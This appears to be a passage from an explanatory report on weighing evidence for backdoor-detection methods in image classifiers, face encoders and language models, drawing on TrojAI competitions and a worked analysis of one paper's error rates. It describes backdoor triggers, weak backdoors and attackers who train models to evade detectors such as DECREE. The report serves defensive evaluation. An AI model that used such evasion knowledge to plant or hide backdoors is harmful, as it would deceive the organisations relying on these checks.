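The strength of the evidence for a detection method depends partly on how many models the researchers tested and whether they had used the same models to develop the method. Showing a thousand triggered photographs to one backdoored model provides evidence about only that model. In a TrojAI image round in February 2021, several early detectors from one team did very well on the models NIST had released but poorly on the withheld ones. Another team's detectors worked on the models from one round but not on those from the rounds before and after it.

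Did the researchers discard weak backdoors? Unnervik and colleagues did, and so did TrojAI. The "leftovers" collection of the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes models that missed the requirements for accuracy or attack success. Reese and colleagues report what happened when evaluators ran detectors on such models:

- For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well as before. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.
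- For large language models, the official round required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

A saliency map is weaker evidence of a backdoor if the people interpreting it already knew the trigger. Anyone who knows that there is a sticker on the left cheek will easily see it in a blurry map. A competition described by Reese and colleagues shows how to avoid this. Entrants tried to reconstruct the triggers of an image classifier as recognisable pictures, and 100 people then chose what each picture showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For one entry, FEUD, 92% recognised the clownfish trigger, but only 5% to 27% recognised each of the four triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Researchers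 could test saliency maps in the same way, with some maps from clean encoders mixed in.

A patch can change a model's answer just by covering part of the picture, so a claimed detection is more convincing if it includes a control for this. TrojAI's evaluators compared patches optimised to fool a traffic-sign model with plain black patches and random noise. In the background, the black and noise patches did nothing. On the sign itself, they changed some answers, and a few small black patches still had an effect. The optimised patches always worked best. Without the plain patches, it would have been unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern rather than from hiding the sign.

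A detection method that hasn't been tested against attackers who know about it may still catch careless attackers, but its published miss rate probably doesn't apply to careful ones. The trigger search DECREE, for example, missed an encoder trained by an attacker who knew about the search. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a public competition, had a separate track for backdoors designed to evade detection.

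### The questions applied to one paper

Raj and colleagues searched for triggers among things people wear. Their paper is a good example because they report failures as well as successes.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Open-set or closed-set? | Closed-set classifiers |
| How many models? | 10 backdoored and 10 clean for detection, and 50 backdoored for identifying single triggers |
| Were weak backdoors included? | The triggers worked 99% of the time on average |
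| Did the researchers know the trigger? | They gave the search the same five types of accessory that the attacker used |
| Was there a control for covering the face? | The search also ran on clean networks, but there was no separate test with neutral objects |
| Was there an attacker who knew of the search? | None reported |

For a customer who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor, the relevant figures are the 6% miss rate and the 50% false alarm rate, not the headline 74% of triggers identified. The search separated backdoored networks from clean ones better than chance (AUC 0.817), but the error rates are very uncertain because so few networks were tested. Five false alarms on 10 clean networks are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%.

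If the published rates are accurate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.94 / 0.50 = 1.9. This raises an initial probability of 1% to about 1.9%, which is too low to justify accusing a supplier. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.12, which lowers the same 1% to about 0.12%. The search is therefore better at ruling out a backdoor than at confirming one, provided that any backdoor is strong and its trigger resembles something in the collection.

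### Standards and government guidance

No standard or government guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify how to test a biometric system for backdoors. Standards for presentation attacks can't substitute for such guidance because, as Unnervik and colleagues point out, checks for those attacks look for signs of a print, screen or mask, and a real moustache worn as a backdoor trigger shows none of these.

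TrojAI is the closest thing to an official evaluation. Its tasks included traffic signs, malware and language models but not face recognition, so an airport can't use its error rates. Adapting detectors from one type of model to another took substantial work. Many detectors were also very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, that a supplier may not disclose.

An airport or certification body could reuse TrojAI's procedure by training clean and backdoored face encoders, releasing some to developers, and withholding the rest. Developers would submit their detectors as sealed software, and the evaluator would run them on the withheld encoders. Testing on a second withheld set would show whether developers had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

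Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. They also call for standardised test methods and advise combining model tests with input filtering, monitoring during use, and checks on where the data and model came from. They describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem, so a customer who confirms a backdoor should replace the encoder rather than try to repair it.
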